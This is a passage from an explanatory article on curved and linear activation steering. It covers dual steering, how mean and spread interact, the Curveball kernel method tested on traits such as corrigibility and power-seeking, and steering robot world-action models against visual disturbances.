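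Dual steering also moves in the space of averages, but it aims to give a probe a chosen reading while changing the output distribution as little as possible. In one test, the goal was to steer an image model from "a photo of one cat" towards dogs. Adding the probe's weights to the activation made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result along the way. Dual steering moved probability from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle, preserving the bicycle. The proof that it preserves such features assumes that outputs come in matched pairs like these, and it is unclear what the pairs would be for a mean that can take any value.

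### Orthogonal curves that do not add up

If mean and spread were separate, we could combine them by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other. Sarfati and colleagues used this method to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread. Their predictions failed, and they suggest that the two parameters interact.

The formula for the normal distribution gives a reason to expect this at the last layer. Apart from a constant, the log probability of the number y is

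−(y − 500)² / (2σ²) + (μ − 500)(y − 500) / σ²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The second term contains both. Suppose that we start at a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, take the step that raises the mean to 600, and add the step that raises the standard deviation to 200. The sum of the two steps gives a standard deviation of 200 but a mean of 900, because the step for the mean is now four times as effective.

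This interaction can occur without curvature. The formula is linear in 1/σ² and (μ − 500)/σ², so exact normal distributions lie on a flat surface at the last layer, and each of those two quantities could have a fixed vector. The mean and standard deviation could not, because the shift needed to change either one depends on the current standard deviation. A curve fitted at one standard deviation would therefore be wrong at another, so controlling both variables requires a surface fitted to both.

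### Curves without labelled values

Many traits have no scale like that of weekdays or ages. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a curved steering method that needs only two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without.

The method uses a polynomial kernel, which compares two activations x and y by (x·y + γ)² or (x·y + γ)³. This is equivalent to taking the ordinary dot product of two longer lists, which also include products of each activation's entries, such as a² and ab for entries a and b. The method finds the main directions of variation among these longer lists and the average position of each set of examples. To steer, it moves an activation's position along the straight line from one average to the other, then converts the new position back into an activation. This conversion is approximate, so the method stores the part of the original activation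 that the conversion cannot reproduce and adds that part back at the end.

A straight step in the longer list generally corresponds to a curved path among the activations, so the same step moves different inputs in different directions and by different amounts. To illustrate this, the researchers divided examples of corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, into clusters and calculated an ordinary steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall vector and formed two groups.

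They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first four traits, the table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the trait. For the others, it gives the increase in a score from 0 to 100 that another language model assigned.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
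| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had a larger effect than the fixed vector in ten of the sixteen comparisons and a smaller effect in five, and they tied in one. In Llama, the fixed vector did better on corrigibility, the researchers' example of how much local directions vary. Variation in local directions is therefore not enough to predict which method will work better. The fixed vectors for the first four traits in Phi were very weak, which could be due to curvature or to a poor choice of layer or strength.

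The study's direct evidence of curvature is also uncertain. The researchers trained networks to compress the activations, then compared the straight-line distance between compressed points with the length of the shortest path between them, measured in the original activations. They interpret ratios of path length to straight-line distance well above 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But the two distances have different units. If the compression shrank all lengths to a third, the ratio would be 3 even in a flat space.

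The table measures how strongly each method changes its target, but not how much it changes other traits. It is therefore evidence that Curveball gives stronger control, but can't show whether Curveball controls traits more separately.

### Local linearity in robot models

World-action models predict both future video frames and a robot's next movements. They often fail when the camera moves or the image is noisy. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to correct these failures by steering the models along straight lines.

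For each kind of disturbance, they calculated the average difference between activations from good and disturbed runs. One method adds this vector at a fixed strength. The other adjusts its strength to the current activation. If v is the direction, z the activation after reduction to 64 dimensions and β the target value, the correction at each layer is

u = K(β − v·z)v.

The correction is zero when the activation already has the target value. The matrix K comes from a standard control engineering method that balances the remaining error against the size of the corrections, using a linear approximation of how each layer affects the next.

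The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that the robots completed, averaged over three to five tasks.

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed strength | Adjusted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | camera position | 46 | 49 | 59 |
| Cosmos-Policy | gripper position | 61 | 63 | 73 |
| Cosmos-Policy | image noise | 27 | 67 | 59 |
| DiT4DiT | gripper position | 66 | 66 | 72 |
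| DiT4DiT | image noise | 16 | 43 | 49 |
| LingBot-VA | camera position | 48 | 41 | 51 |
| LingBot-VA | gripper position | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| LingBot-VA | image noise | 59 | 38 | 56 |

Each average comes from 90 to 150 runs, so gaps of less than about ten points could be chance. The gains against image noise in the first two models are much larger, so straight directions can be enough for a useful correction. Neither method clearly helped in LingBot-VA. The researchers had predicted this, because good and disturbed runs were hard to separate in the three main dimensions of that model's activations.

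The fixed vector worked only in a narrow range of strengths. Against image noise in Cosmos-Policy, the average success rate was 51 per cent at a strength of 0.05, 67 at 0.1, 33 at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. The figure in the table is the best of these, so it somewhat overstates how well the vector works.

"Locally linear" here means that a linear map approximates how a small change in one layer's activation affects the next layer. It doesn't mean that camera position lies along a straight line. The directions differed between tasks, and the researchers had to find groups of tasks that shared one. Their check of the linear approximation was lenient because it compared the whole predicted and actual activations, which would be similar after any small change, even if the change itself was predicted poorly.

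These experiments did not include a curved method, so they do not show that straight steering is as good as curved steering. The steering was also meant only to return the model to its normal state, not to set the camera position to any desired value.

### Choosing between a line and a curve

How much a curve helps depends mainly on the length of the move. On a circle, the midpoint of a straight move misses the circle by 0.4 per cent of the radius if the move spans 10 degrees, 3 per cent for 30 degrees and 29 per cent for 90 degrees. A fixed vector is therefore a reasonable first choice for small changes from a known starting point. To check whether it also works for longer moves, we can calculate the vector between neighbouring values at several places. If the vectors agree, one of them is enough. If the starting point varies but the direction does not, adjusting the strength to the current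 activation is simpler than fitting a curve.

For a variable with a few separate values, such as weekdays, it is usually enough to store the average activation for each value and move directly to the one we want. Fitting a curve is worth the effort when an ordered variable has many values and we need to stop at values in between. The fit requires examples with known values, and the choice of curve matters most where there are few examples. When two variables interact, as mean and spread do, the examples have to cover combinations of both.

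Curveball doesn't need known values, but Raval and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each trait, and the method adds computation for every token. The fixed vector did better on several traits, so it makes sense to test both methods. Dual steering works without a curve, but it needs an accurate probe and applies directly only at the softmax layer.

It is not yet clear that the behaviours that matter most in practice have a curve to steer along. Wurgaft and colleagues tested variables whose values the model outputs as a single token, and they acknowledge that traits such as sycophancy show up over whole answers and in subtler ways. There is no agreed scale of sycophancy with examples at each point, so a researcher would have to decide what the curve's coordinate measures before fitting one.
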